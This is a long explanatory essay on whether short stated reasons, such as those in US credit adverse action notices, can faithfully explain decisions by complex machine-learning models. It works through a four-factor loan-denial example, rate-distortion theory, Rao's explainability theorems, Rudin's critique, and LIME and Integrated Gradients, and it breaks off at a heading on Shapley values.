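# Can a Short Reason Faithfully Explain a Complex Machine-Learning Decision?

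## A loan denial and three demands on its explanation

A machine-learning model is a formula whose internal numbers a computer has fitted to past cases. Explaining one of its decisions means saying, in terms a person can follow, why the model produced that output for that case. Explainable AI, the research field that develops such explanations, became more urgent in the 2010s because of public concern about biased decisions in criminal sentencing and credit. Credit is a good test case because American lenders have to give reasons and already use these models. When FinRegLab's *The Use of Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2021) surveyed the market, the models were in effect deciding tens of thousands of applications a week.

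When a US creditor refuses credit or worsens the terms, it must give the applicant an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons for the decision. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to the 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

A reason in such a notice is a few words long, for instance "too many recent delinquencies", while the model behind it may hold millions of numbers. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that some decisions of advanced AI systems admit no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. In one of his examples, a neural network assesses a mortgage application using a hundred descriptors of the applicant. An explanation that lists all hundred, with every number in the network,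 is of little use to anyone, and one that gives only the top one or two is inaccurate because the others also contributed. The argument is hard to assess as it stands because Yampolskiy does not separate the descriptors from the numbers inside the network, and he treats an incomplete explanation as an inaccurate one.

### From an application to a decision

A lender starts with records of past customers. Each record holds what the lender knew when the customer applied and whether the customer later defaulted. The details known at application are the model's factors (called features in the technical literature). The lender fits a model to the records to get a function that turns a new applicant's factors into a probability of default, and declines the application if that probability exceeds a cut-off. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked on model risk at the bank Wells Fargo, describe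 the process this way in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. They add that real decisions are often messier because a person is involved and the model only guides them.

Most credit models calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of default and the probability of repayment. A log-odds of 0 means a 50 percent probability of default, and negative values mean that repayment is more likely than default. The scale is convenient because contributions to it can be added. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example in which new information raises a default probability from 10 to 20 percent. The odds go from 1 to 9 to 1 to 4, a factor of 2.25, and the log-odds rise by 0.81. The same rise would take an applicant from 50 percent to about 69 percent.

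The simplest of the three common model forms is the points scorecard. Its developer divides each factor into bands, such as ranges of utilization, the share of available revolving credit that the applicant has drawn. For each band, the developer computes how common it was among past defaulters relative to customers who repaid, and takes the logarithm. This value is called the weight of evidence. The score is the sum of these values over all factors, each multiplied by a fitted coefficient. It can be calculated by hand, but the method is rigid. As Sudjianto and Burakov point out, a utilization of 85 percent gets the same value in a fifteen-year credit file with no late payments as in a two-year file with recent past-due accounts.

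Boosted decision trees drop that restriction. A decision tree is a branching set of questions, such as whether the oldest account is less than two years old and, if so, whether utilization is above 80 percent. Each path ends in a leaf that holds a number. Training builds one small tree, then another that corrects part of what the first got wrong, and so on. The model's log-odds are a starting value plus the number in the leaf the applicant reaches in each tree. Leaves in the first tree roughly reproduce the scorecard's logarithms, except that a leaf can stand for a combination of bands from several factors. The model can therefore contain interactions, which are effects that two or more factors have only in combination.

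Interactions can even reverse the direction of a factor's effect. Sudjianto and Burakov built such a case into simulated credit data. Higher utilization always raises the risk in a long-established file, but in a very young file with no serious delinquency it lowers the risk while utilization is still low. No single column of points for utilization can represent both effects. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, found a milder version in data on 6 million UK mortgages. When they plotted the effect of the interest rate on predicted default, a linear model gave a straight line and their machine-learning model gave "a slightly muddled up-and-down of dots".

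A neural network, the third form, passes the factors through layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a fixed offset, and, in the most common design, replaces a negative total with zero before passing it on. The last unit outputs the prediction. Suppose two of the inputs are short credit history and high utilization, each coded 1 if present and 0 if not. A unit that adds the two and subtracts 1 will output 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. If the next layer multiplies that output by 4, the network contains an interaction worth 4 points of log-odds. Training can produce such a unit without anyone designing it, because the unit reduces errors on past cases. Usually, though, training spreads the pattern across many units that each do several other things.

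### Weights are not factors

Factors, weights and patterns need separate names. Factors are facts about the applicant, weights are numbers inside the model, and patterns are what a network forms between the two. "Millions of weighted factors" nearly always means millions of weights acting on far fewer factors, and Yampolskiy's phrase "literally billions of contributing factors" also blurs the distinction between factors and weights.

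Published counts support this. Nair and colleagues fitted a demonstration network to ten factors, with hidden layers of 23, 35 and 15 units. With one weight per connection and one offset per unit, the network has 1,649 weights and offsets. A digital-lending network in *PDx* (2025) has one input unit per factor and 79,051 weights and offsets. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), a study of how regulators might oversee lenders' algorithms, used just over 500 factors in a realistic underwriting exercise.

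The largest well-documented case is a credit model at the digital bank Nubank that serves more than 100 million customers. *Your Spending Needs Attention* (Braithwaite, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2025) describes its two parts. One uses 291 conventional factors, such as credit bureau scores and average spending over a period. The other is a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 330 million weights. It processes the customer's raw transactions as a sequence of up to 2,048 tokens, which are short codes for the amount, date and text of each payment. On AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks defaulters above other customers, the combined model beat boosted trees using only the 291 factors by 1.25 percent, about three times the gain that had typically mattered to the business. Banks have a reason to build even larger models, because credit scoring was among the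 tasks that gained most from larger sizes in Revolut's *PRAGMA* (2026) family of models, which runs from 10 million to 1 billion weights.

The distinction between weights and factors matters because a weight can't be a reason for a decision. The 330 million weights at Nubank are the same for every customer scored by that version of the model, so none of them distinguishes a refused applicant from an approved one. Reasons have to come from the factors, and there are only hundreds of those.

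This is only limited reassurance, because even 291 factors form 42,195 pairs, any of which might interact, and an astronomical number of larger combinations. The Nubank model also makes it less clear what counts as a factor. Its transformer condenses a customer's history into 1,024 numbers that nobody defined or named. Those numbers carry enough of the old information that the bank could drop 90 percent of the hand-made transaction factors they had made redundant, with no loss in performance. A lender can print "average spending over six months" in a notice, but it has no ready wording for the network's replacement.

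### The denial

One small case is enough to show what explanations have to do. Let a lender's model be a network with millions of weights, and compare a refused applicant with a reference applicant, someone whom the same model would approve. The two are alike in every factor but four. The refused applicant has a short credit history, high utilization, a delinquency (a payment at least 30 days late) and several recent inquiries, the entries that appear in a credit file when its owner applies for credit. For people who differ from the reference applicant only in these respects, the whole network comes down to this:

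log-odds of default = −7 + 4 × (short history *and* high utilization) + 3 × (delinquency) + 2.5 × (recent inquiries)

Each bracket counts as 1 if the description fits and 0 if it does not, so the reference applicant scores −7. Short history and high utilization add 4 only when both are present. The refused applicant has all four features and scores 2.5, a default probability of about 92 percent. The lender denies credit above a score of −1, or about 27 percent, close to the 25 percent that Nair and colleagues used in their demonstration. The three effects (4, 3 and 2.5) come from an illustration by Shanklin and colleagues. The reference level and the cut-off are additions that turn their illustration into a complete decision.

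### Faithful, complete, comprehensible

An explanation is faithful if it is true to what the model did with this case. Shanklin and colleagues treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, measured by how accurately the explanation portrays what the model does with one particular input. An explanation can therefore be faithful even when the model's data are wrong. If the delinquency belongs to someone else with the same name and reached the file by mistake, "delinquency" is still a faithful reason for the refusal, and a very useful one, since it points the applicant to the error. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) describes the test as "not how much is said but whether what is said holds", and requires that factors presented as decisive were in fact decisive.

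A complete explanation names everything the decision depended on, a matter this test sets aside. The literature does not always use the term this way. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (2020) describes a dilemma of "completeness vs. interpretability" in which completeness means describing the system's operation accurately. By that definition every omission is an inaccuracy, which is how Yampolskiy gets from "98 descriptors left out" to "not accurate". But omitting a factor amounts to a false statement only if the reader has reason to think the list is exhaustive. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly argues that some of the written reasoning by language models that a common test scores as unfaithful may be merely incomplete.

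A comprehensible reason is short and plain enough for the intended reader to understand and use, but it need not seem sensible. *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (Selbst and Barocas, 2018) distinguishes inscrutable models, which people cannot understand even when they can inspect them, from nonintuitive models, which rest on statistical relationships that people can state but cannot make sense of. If a notice gave a customer's choice of browser as the reason for a refusal, the customer might understand the notice but not see why the browser should matter.

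An explanation of the four-factor denial can easily satisfy any two of these demands and fail the third. The lender could hand over every weight in the network and the applicant's data. This explanation would be accurate and complete, since anyone with a computer could use it to rerun the decision. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that only such a listing, with the output of every unit included, would contain all the information behind a prediction. He also cites an early finding, since replicated, that too much information overwhelms the reader and defeats the explanation. Reading the Nubank transformer's weights at one per second, without stopping, would take more than ten years.

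"Bad credit" has the opposite problem. It is plain and, as far as it goes, true, since all four differences are blemishes in a credit record. But it would be equally true of almost anyone the lender turns down, and this applicant cannot tell from it whether the trouble was a late payment, a maxed-out card or too many applications. It is easy for such a vague explanation to be faithful, because a statement with so little content is seldom wrong about the model.

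Now suppose the notice reads: "We deduct points for a short history, for high utilization, for a delinquency and for recent inquiries, and you had all four." This explanation is easy to follow, fits the outcome, and names every factor that separated the applicant from the reference applicant. But it is false, because this model deducts nothing for a short history alone or for high utilization alone. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) warns that an explanation can give the same prediction as the model and still be inconsistent with the model's actual calculations. The applicant has no way to notice the error, and a bias toward simple descriptions may keep the lender from noticing it too. *Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* describes this human bias as strong and says it can lead researchers to build persuasive systems when they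 meant to build transparent ones.

The three demands do not always conflict. In a case this small, one sentence can meet them all: "short history combined with high utilization, a delinquency, and recent inquiries". It works because only four factors differ and only two of them interact. Even then, it is complete only as a comparison with this reference applicant. Some models are also simple enough that their own calculation can serve as the explanation. But with hundreds of differing factors and unknown interactions, one sentence can no longer meet all three demands, and a lender has to decide what to give up.

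### One decision or the whole model

How much the lender must give up depends on what the explanation covers. A local explanation concerns one decision, and a global one concerns the model's behavior on all inputs. Jung and Bracke distinguish the two by audience. A customer wants to know what about her made her mortgage rate high, while a manager wants to know how the model works in general. They averaged thousands of local explanations to build a global one, and found that the age of the mortgage was the most important driver of predicted default. For a particular borrower, the main driver might instead be the price of the house. An explanation that is faithful to the model as a whole can therefore be false for an individual borrower, and an adverse action notice has to be accurate about the borrower who receives it.

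Explaining a single prediction is in one way easier than explaining the whole model. According to *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), local methods are based on the premise that an explanation of one prediction can be faithful to the model around that case and still simple enough to understand, while an explanation of the whole model gets closer to a copy of the model as it becomes more faithful.

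For boosted trees and neural networks, local explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that a separate procedure produces them after training without changing the model. Jung and Bracke compare theirs to repeatedly questioning a partner who has just ended a relationship. The procedure varies the inputs, records how the output changes, and infers from those changes what drove the decision. It doesn't need to examine the model's weights, so it is practical for a network of any size. But the stated reason comes from a second calculation, and somebody has to check that it agrees with the model's own.

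## Explanation as lossy compression

An explanation that stands in for a whole model is a lossy compression of it, so its length limits how faithful it can be. Compression is lossy when the original cannot be recovered exactly. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) gives the example of JPEG, which discards fine detail that does not matter to the human eye. A notice that gives a refused applicant four reasons may seem false because it is so much smaller than the model, but this limit does not apply to it, because the applicant does not need a stand-in for the whole model.

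### The fewest bits for a given error

Information theorists measure information in bits, and ruling out half of the probability yields one bit. *A visual introduction to information theory* (Pinkard and Waller, 2022) uses the running example of an urn of marbles in four colors. If the colors are equally common, an exact record of the draws takes 2 bits per marble, because two yes-or-no answers pick out one color from four.

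Now suppose there is room for only 1 bit per marble. A crude code uses that bit to record whether the marble is in the blue-gray pair or the green-yellow pair. Guessing the color within the pair is then wrong for half the marbles. By the standard formula, coding long runs of marbles together can reduce the errors to about 19 percent, and no code using 1 bit per marble can do better. With no bits, the best anyone can do is answer "blue" every time and be wrong on three marbles in four.

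These three points (0 bits and 75 percent errors, 1 bit and 19 percent, 2 bits and none) lie on the rate-distortion curve. The rate is the number of bits kept, the distortion is the average error after decompression, and the curve gives the fewest bits needed for each level of error. The curve shows diminishing returns. In the marble example, the first bit removes 56 percentage points of error and the second removes the remaining 19.

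Someone has to choose what counts as an error before the curve can be drawn. They might count wrong colors, or weight some confusions more heavily than others. Pinkard and Waller also warn that keeping information does not guarantee low distortion. If a decoder swaps every color for a different one by a fixed rule, no information is lost, since anyone who knows the rule can undo it, but every color in the record is wrong. A lender would have the same problem if its software consistently printed "recent inquiries" in place of "high utilization."

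### Sixteen bits against 32 million

For a refused loan, the model corresponds to the source, the stated reason to the short code, and unfaithfulness to the distortion. If the lender prints 4 reasons from a standard list of 40, there are 91,390 possible combinations, so the notice carries at most about 16.5 bits (the base-2 logarithm of 91,390). (If the order of the reasons also means something, the figure is about 21.) A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits, nearly two million times the 16.5 bits in the notice.

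Both the size of the file and the choice of source inflate the ratio. Much of what a trained network stores is noise. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* describes how this noise dominates any estimate of a model's complexity based on lossless compression of its weights, so it uses lossy compression instead, keeping only what the model's performance requires. A million weights may therefore hold a fairly simple rule plus a lot of irrelevant detail.

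Most of the model also has no bearing on any one applicant. For the refusal in the previous section, the network reduced to a formula in four features: short history, high utilization, a delinquency and recent inquiries. That comparison has sixteen possible applicants, one for each combination of the features. With the cut-off at −1, the formula refuses only the three who have a short history, high utilization and at least one of the other two features. Recording a yes or no for each of the sixteen takes 16 bits, however many weights the network has. That is slightly less than the notice can carry, so being short does not by itself make a reason unfaithful.

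Writers have applied the compression analogy to quite different things. *Structure or Noise?* (2007) used rate-distortion theory to search for simpler models of a process, treating each model as a message sent over a channel of limited capacity. *Rate Distortion For Model Compression* (2018) applied the theory to a network's parameters. *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions* (2019) and *Zorro* (2021) compress the input instead, looking for a few parts of it that nearly determine the output when the rest vary at random. More recently, the newsletter essay *Every Explanation Is a Simplification* uses the analogy to compare families of explanation methods by what each discards.

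For a credit notice, the input is the more natural source to compress. The 291 conventional factors in Nubank's model, at 32 bits each, total 9,312 bits, about 560 times the size of the notice. That is still a drastic reduction, but a person who knows which facts matter could plausibly make it.

### Rao's theorems

In the most ambitious version of the analogy, an explanation compresses everything the model does. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount. In Rao's setup, an explanation is a function that takes the same inputs as the model and returns the same kind of output.

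All explanations with a complexity of at most k bits form a class, written I_k. Since there are only 2^(k+1) − 1 programs of that length or shorter, the class has at most that many members. For a model f, Rao defines the explanation error function as the smallest error that any member of the class can achieve:

ε_f(k) = inf E(f, g), taken over all g in I_k

The error E can be the average disagreement between f and g over the inputs met in practice, or the worst disagreement over all possible inputs. Either way, ε_f(k) can't rise as k grows, because a larger budget still allows all the shorter explanations. ε_f(k) closely resembles rate-distortion theory's distortion-rate function, which *On Rate-Distortion Theory in Capacity-Limited Cognition & Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as the least distortion achievable within a given limit on bits.

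The sixteen applicants give a small version of Rao's function, with plain words in place of programs.

| Explanation of the model | Decisions it gets wrong, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| It approves everyone | 3 |
| It refuses people with both a short history and high utilization | 1 |
| It refuses people with both of these and also a delinquency or recent inquiries | 0 |
| It refuses people with at least three of the four marks | 2 |

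Across the first three rows, added length brings diminishing returns. The explanation in the last row is about as long as the second but does worse because it treats the four marks as interchangeable. By the worst-case measure, though, every row except the exact one scores the same, because a single wrong answer is the largest possible error when the output is yes or no.

Rao's central result, the Complexity Gap Theorem, is that any explanation significantly simpler than the model must differ from it on at least one input. To prove this, suppose a simpler explanation gave the same output as the model on every input. The program that computes the explanation would then also compute the model. But that program is shorter than the shortest program for the model, which is a contradiction.

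The theorem is correct, but it nearly restates the definition of "shortest program". It guarantees only one disagreement and doesn't identify where it occurs. If Nubank's 291 factors could each take only two values, there would be about 4 × 10^87 possible applicants. The theorem would hold even if an explanation were wrong about only one of them, and that applicant never existed. Nor can anyone calculate how large the gap is for a particular model, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable in general. Requiring exactness can also make a description much longer. If a large network has learned a ten-line scorecard plus some noise in the fourth decimal place, describing it exactly might take millions of bits, while describing it to the third decimal place might take a few hundred.

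Rao tries to calculate how much error a short explanation must have. One theorem concerns functions whose output for each input is chosen by a coin toss. Rao claims that any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs. This is false as stated, because an explanation can store 60 percent of the table and give the more common of the remaining answers for every other input, which is wrong on at most 20 percent of all inputs. Rao's proof does work for explanations up to about 18 percent of the table's length, which is still a strong limit. But a credit model is useful because the data behind it are not random, and a short description can exploit the same regularities the model has learned.

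The length of an explanation can also grow exponentially with the number of factors. Rao considers functions whose output changes at no more than a fixed rate L as the inputs change, and explains them by dividing each factor's range into bands and storing one value for every cell of the grid. With ten bands per factor, two factors make 100 cells and ten factors make 10 billion. For d factors and a tolerated error of δ, the explanation's length grows roughly as (L/δ)^d. Rao infers that accurate explanations of high-dimensional financial models would be intractable, and suggests that rules requiring both interpretability and accuracy in credit decisions run into this problem.

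That inference goes too far. The grid shows that so many bits are enough, but a shorter description may exist. Under Rao's own lower bound, rearranged, the length need only grow in proportion to the number of factors. Some functions do need exponentially many bits, because the value in each cell can be nudged up or down independently, and the variants outnumber all the short programs. But a lender's model need not be one of these functions. A scorecard with ten factors and ten bands each also has 10 billion cells, yet about 100 numbers describe it completely because its effects add up. Interactions between factors make a model hard to describe briefly, much more than the number of factors does. Rao also proves a more hopeful bound, in which the exponent depends on how many dimensions the data occupy. If a thousand recorded factors move together so that ten numbers nearly determine them, the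 exponent is ten.

Rao's results are even more favorable for local explanations. Any global explanation is also a local one, so the best local error is never larger than the global error. Rao argues that within a distance r of one case, the necessary length grows only as log(Lr/δ), which would be tiny. The argument holds when the neighborhood is small enough for a single constant to fit it. For larger neighborhoods, the proof relies on a program that returns the right value for each subregion without storing those values, and Rao does not explain where the program would get them.

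Even the secure part is less useful than it seems, because the explanation it supplies is a constant: "applicants very similar to you receive about the same score." This sentence is short and accurate, but it contains no reason for the score. A theory of explanation that counts it as nearly perfect is flawed.

### The trilemma

Rao concludes from these results that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that humans can interpret, and negligible explanation error. Regulators would have to limit model complexity, tolerate some error, or give up explanations that people can follow.

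How much this result matters depends on what "negligible" means. The proof uses worst-case error, so for an approve-or-refuse decision it shows only that a simpler explanation will be wrong for at least one conceivable input. The newsletter essay *The Explainability Trilemma* accepts Rao's result and applies it to rules including the EU's AI Act, but also describes a way around it. The explanation and the model may disagree only on inputs that never occur, such as physically impossible combinations of measurements in a retinal scan. In credit data, an impossible input would be a two-year-old credit file whose oldest account is fifteen years old. The essay adds that this protection lasts only as long as the inputs stay the same. A lender that starts marketing to recent immigrants, for example, may receive many applications of a kind its explanations were never checked on.

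The trilemma is a sound warning against promising a simple replica of a complicated model, but it doesn't rule out a lender giving a refused applicant a true reason. Rao's framework leaves room for this, because Rao recommends that regulators set requirements for particular purposes, each with its own relevant set of inputs. The set relevant to an adverse action notice is very small.

### Where the analogy misleads

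The constant explanation passed Rao's test because the test scores explanations by how well they imitate the model. A notice instead has to explain one past decision, whose outcome its reader already knows. A reason such as "delinquency" does not map applicants to scores, so nobody can use it to get a decision from another person's data.

This is also why a short reason differs from a compressed photograph. Software can rebuild recognizably the same picture from a JPEG file, and a network with compressed weights can still score applicants, but nobody can rebuild a credit model from four phrases. The person reading the letter has to fill in what is missing, and what they fill in depends on what they already know about credit. An expert may see "high utilization" and recall that it tends to matter more in a thin file, while another reader may not know what utilization is.

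Bit counts don't measure this. A lender could number all 91,390 possible sets of reasons and write to the applicant, "Your reason set is 48,211." The number carries the same 16.5 bits as the four phrases, but it is useless to anyone without the key. Program length has a similar weakness as a measure of human understanding. A few lines of code can generate digits that no person could predict, while a long list of plain rules may be tedious but clear. Rao equates Kolmogorov complexity with the mental resources needed to grasp a function, but leaves measures that better fit human cognition to future work. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, instead define understanding by what a person is able to do, which can't be determined from the text alone.

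The right measure of distortion also depends on what the reader wants to do. The explanation in the second row of the table, "it refuses people with both a short history and high utilization", is right about 15 of the 16 applicants. That might be enough for a manager who wants a rough idea of the model. It is a poor explanation for an applicant with a mistaken delinquency on file, because it omits the one item worth disputing. A regulator looking for discrimination would care less about the number of errors than about whether they fall on one group.

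The limits in rate-distortion theory apply to the average error across long sequences of messages. A lender that sends thousands of notices may reasonably judge them by their average error, but each applicant receives only one, and if it is false, the accuracy of the others does not help that applicant.

### Must a post-hoc explanation be wrong?

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reaches a conclusion like Rao's without information theory. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes. If an explanation were completely faithful to the model, it would equal the model, and the lender could use the explanation instead. An explanation that people need alongside a black box must therefore differ from it somewhere. If it agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, it is wrong 10 percent of the time, and someone who cannot tell which cases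 those are has no good ground for trusting it in any of them. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can read directly.

This argument is hard to fault when applied to substitutes for the whole model, and Rao's theorem is in effect a formal version of it. But it depends on Rudin's definition of an explanation as a separate model that replicates most of the black box's behavior. A statement about one decision can be entirely true even if it cannot replace the model. For example, "short history combined with high utilization, a delinquency, and recent inquiries" is faithful to the refusal of our applicant, though no lender could use it in place of the model. It therefore does not follow that a reason of this kind "must be wrong," although the worry about not knowing which explanations are wrong still applies.

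Rudin's other argument, which is more damaging for credit notices, is that an explanation can match a model's outputs but not its calculations, like the four separate deductions in the previous section. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused the tool of depending on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a model that uses race can reproduce much of what COMPAS does even if COMPAS does not use race. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" and reserve the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model computes.

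The sixteen applicants are a small example of this. The rule "at least three of the four marks" makes two mistakes, both on applicants the model approves, who therefore never receive a notice. The rule matches the model's decision for every refused applicant, so a lender that checked its explanations only against its refusals would find no errors, even though the rule misses the one interaction in the model.

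### When a false account still helps

Several philosophers of science think Rudin's standard is too strict, because many useful scientific explanations are strictly false. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, grants that post-hoc methods calculate differently from the models they explain and sometimes produce different outputs, but he denies that this prevents them from giving real understanding. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas molecules do not interact, yet it helps people understand why a gas at constant temperature takes up less room under higher pressure. Philosophers call such a deliberate falsehood an idealization.

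Fleisher's main example is LIME, a method that fits a simple weighted sum to a model's outputs for cases close to the one being explained. He finds it has three benefits that idealizations bring to science. The sum is simple enough to work out on paper. It sets the influence of minor factors to zero, which marks them as unimportant. It also focuses on the patterns the reader cares about. A loan applicant gains more from learning that a slightly higher income would have changed the result than from learning the effect of an enormous change in past borrowing, so it makes sense to study small changes and ignore large ones.

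Daniel Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression* (2019), goes further and treats compression as part of understanding itself. He argues that people understand something when they have a compact representation of it from which they can generate the information they need. This suggests that checking whether readers can draw correct conclusions from a reason is a better test than counting bits. A notice that lists short history and high utilization separately fails this test because its reader will draw the wrong conclusion about people who have only one of the two.

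One gap in Fleisher's defense, which he partly concedes, is that users of LIME seldom know when its explanations are reliable. Physicists, by contrast, know when the ideal gas law holds, because they can add correction terms for the interactions between molecules and see that these hardly matter at low pressure. Fleisher acknowledges that different explanation methods often disagree about the same decision. He claims only that good idealizations of a model are possible in principle, and many current ones may still be bad.

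Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, tries to distinguish good simplifications from bad ones. She contrasts the gas law with a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the modelers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometers, while nitrogen from farms traveled much farther. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modelers later removed the simplification. The gas law also contains falsehoods, so falsehood alone can't be what makes the Dutch model worse. One influential standard that Sullivan applies allows a model to distort only things that make no difference to the outcome. By that standard, she finds failures in both leading families of post-hoc explanation, those that score factors and those that look for changes that would reverse the decision. She also cites tests in which the best factor-scoring method only approached 85 percent agreement with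 the model.

By this standard, the lender can explain the refused loan without giving the weights or any factor on which the refused applicant and the reference applicant are alike, but cannot split the interaction into two separate deductions. Doing so would misattribute the refusal, the same kind of error as in the nitrogen model. A lender can check for such errors more easily than a physicist can, by changing the factors one at a time and together and rerunning the model.

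## How factor scores are computed

A factor score measures how much one factor contributed to one output of a model. In the refusal from the first section, the model added 3 to the log-odds of default for the delinquency and 2.5 for the recent inquiries, so those two scores look easy to find. But it also added 4 for a short history combined with high utilization, and the formula does not divide that 4 between the two factors. Each method below has its own rule for dividing it, and the rules often give different scores.

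### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works on any model that a user can query. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, each with some of its facts switched off, and records the model's output for each copy. It gives more weight to the copies closest to the original and fits a short weighted sum of factors to the outputs. The coefficients of that sum are the factor scores. Formally, LIME picks the simple formula g that minimizes

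L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f is the model, z runs over the altered copies, and Ω is a penalty on long formulas, usually a limit on the number of factors. Each copy has weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the copy and the original case and σ is the width of the neighborhood. A small σ means only very similar copies count.

The method can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 percent accuracy. The scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to religion but appeared in 22 percent of training examples, almost all of them about atheism.

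A developer can spot a fault like that without exact scores. A lender choosing reasons for a notice needs at least the right order, and the order can depend on σ. Our example has only sixteen possible applicants, so LIME can use all of them instead of a random sample. If D² is the number of facts switched off, the fit gives these scores:

| Width σ | Short history | High utilization | Delinquency | Recent inquiries |
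|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.92 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 3 | 2.5 |

A narrow neighborhood gives nearly all the weight to applicants who differ from the refused one in at most one fact. For them, losing either the short history or the high utilization removes the full 4 points. A wider neighborhood gives more weight to applicants who already lack one of the two, and for them losing the other changes nothing. If the lender limits the formula to two factors, a width of 0.5 selects short history and high utilization, while a width of 2 selects delinquency and recent inquiries for the same model and applicant. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) describes LIME's choices of weighting and penalty as heuristic.

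A LIME score of 3.93 means that, in the weighted sum that best fits similar cases, having this feature adds 3.93 to the log-odds. People often misread such scores as shares of the applicant's result. At a width of 0.5, the four scores sum to about 13.4, but the refused applicant's log-odds are only 9.5 above the reference applicant's. The fitted formula would give the reference applicant log-odds of −10.9 instead of −7. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for credit refusals because the approved applicant used for comparison may be too far from the refused one for a local formula to fit.

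LIME software commonly sorts a numeric factor such as utilization into bins and switches it off by drawing a value from another bin at random. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI*, show that this binning can blur the point at which the model's decision changes, and that anyone who controls the sample used for the fit can manipulate the scores. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) shows that the random draws also make the scores uncertain. Ribeiro and colleagues warned that there may be no faithful short linear formula if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the case. They suggested reporting how well the formula fits, which would at least help a lender spot the worst cases.

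### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

For a neural network, software can directly compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes when one factor changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Suppose the network computes its interaction using the unit described in the first section, whose output stays at zero until short history and high utilization sum to more than 1. For the refused applicant, the gradients are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, the values that LIME approaches as its neighborhood shrinks.

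A gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, so it is a mistake to read a gradient of zero as proof that a factor did not matter. Imagine a network that adds risk as utilization rises to 80 percent and then levels off. For an applicant at 95 percent the gradient for utilization is zero, even if high utilization cost the applicant the loan. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a function with this kind of flat stretch to show why a gradient at one point is not enough. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, accumulates the gradients on the way from a starting point x′ to the actual case x:

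IG_i = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

F is the model's output, and α goes from 0 at the starting point to 1 at the actual case. All the factors change together along a straight line between these two points, and the integral averages the gradient of F with respect to factor i along that line.

The path starts at the reference applicant. During the first half, short history and high utilization sum to less than 1, so the unit outputs zero and both factors score zero. During the second half, each has a gradient of 4. Each therefore scores 4 × ½ = 2, while delinquency scores 3 and recent inquiries 2.5. The total is 9.5, which equals the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants. This is the adding-up property, which Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum over points along the path. Sundararajan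 and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points are usually enough, and they advise users to check that the scores add up to roughly the right total.

A factor's Integrated Gradients score is its share of the difference in the model's output between the starting point and the case, accumulated along this path. The score therefore depends on the starting point as well as the case, which readers tend to forget. A factor with the same value in both always scores zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that, when the starting point is all zeros, factors at or near zero practically vanish from the explanation.

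For images, researchers often start from a black picture, which shows nothing. A credit file has no obvious equivalent. If the lender set every field to zero, "months since last delinquency" would be zero, and the supposedly neutral applicant would have just missed a payment. The path can also pass through meaningless records, such as one with half a delinquency. The method needs a gradient, so it does not work for boosted trees, whose output changes in jumps.

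Integrated Gradients follows a straight line, but other paths are possible. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that it was the only method based on a single path that always treats interchangeable factors alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and supply corrected versions with different conditions. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with another path, which preserves the adding-up property but may give interchangeable factors different scores.

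### Shapley values

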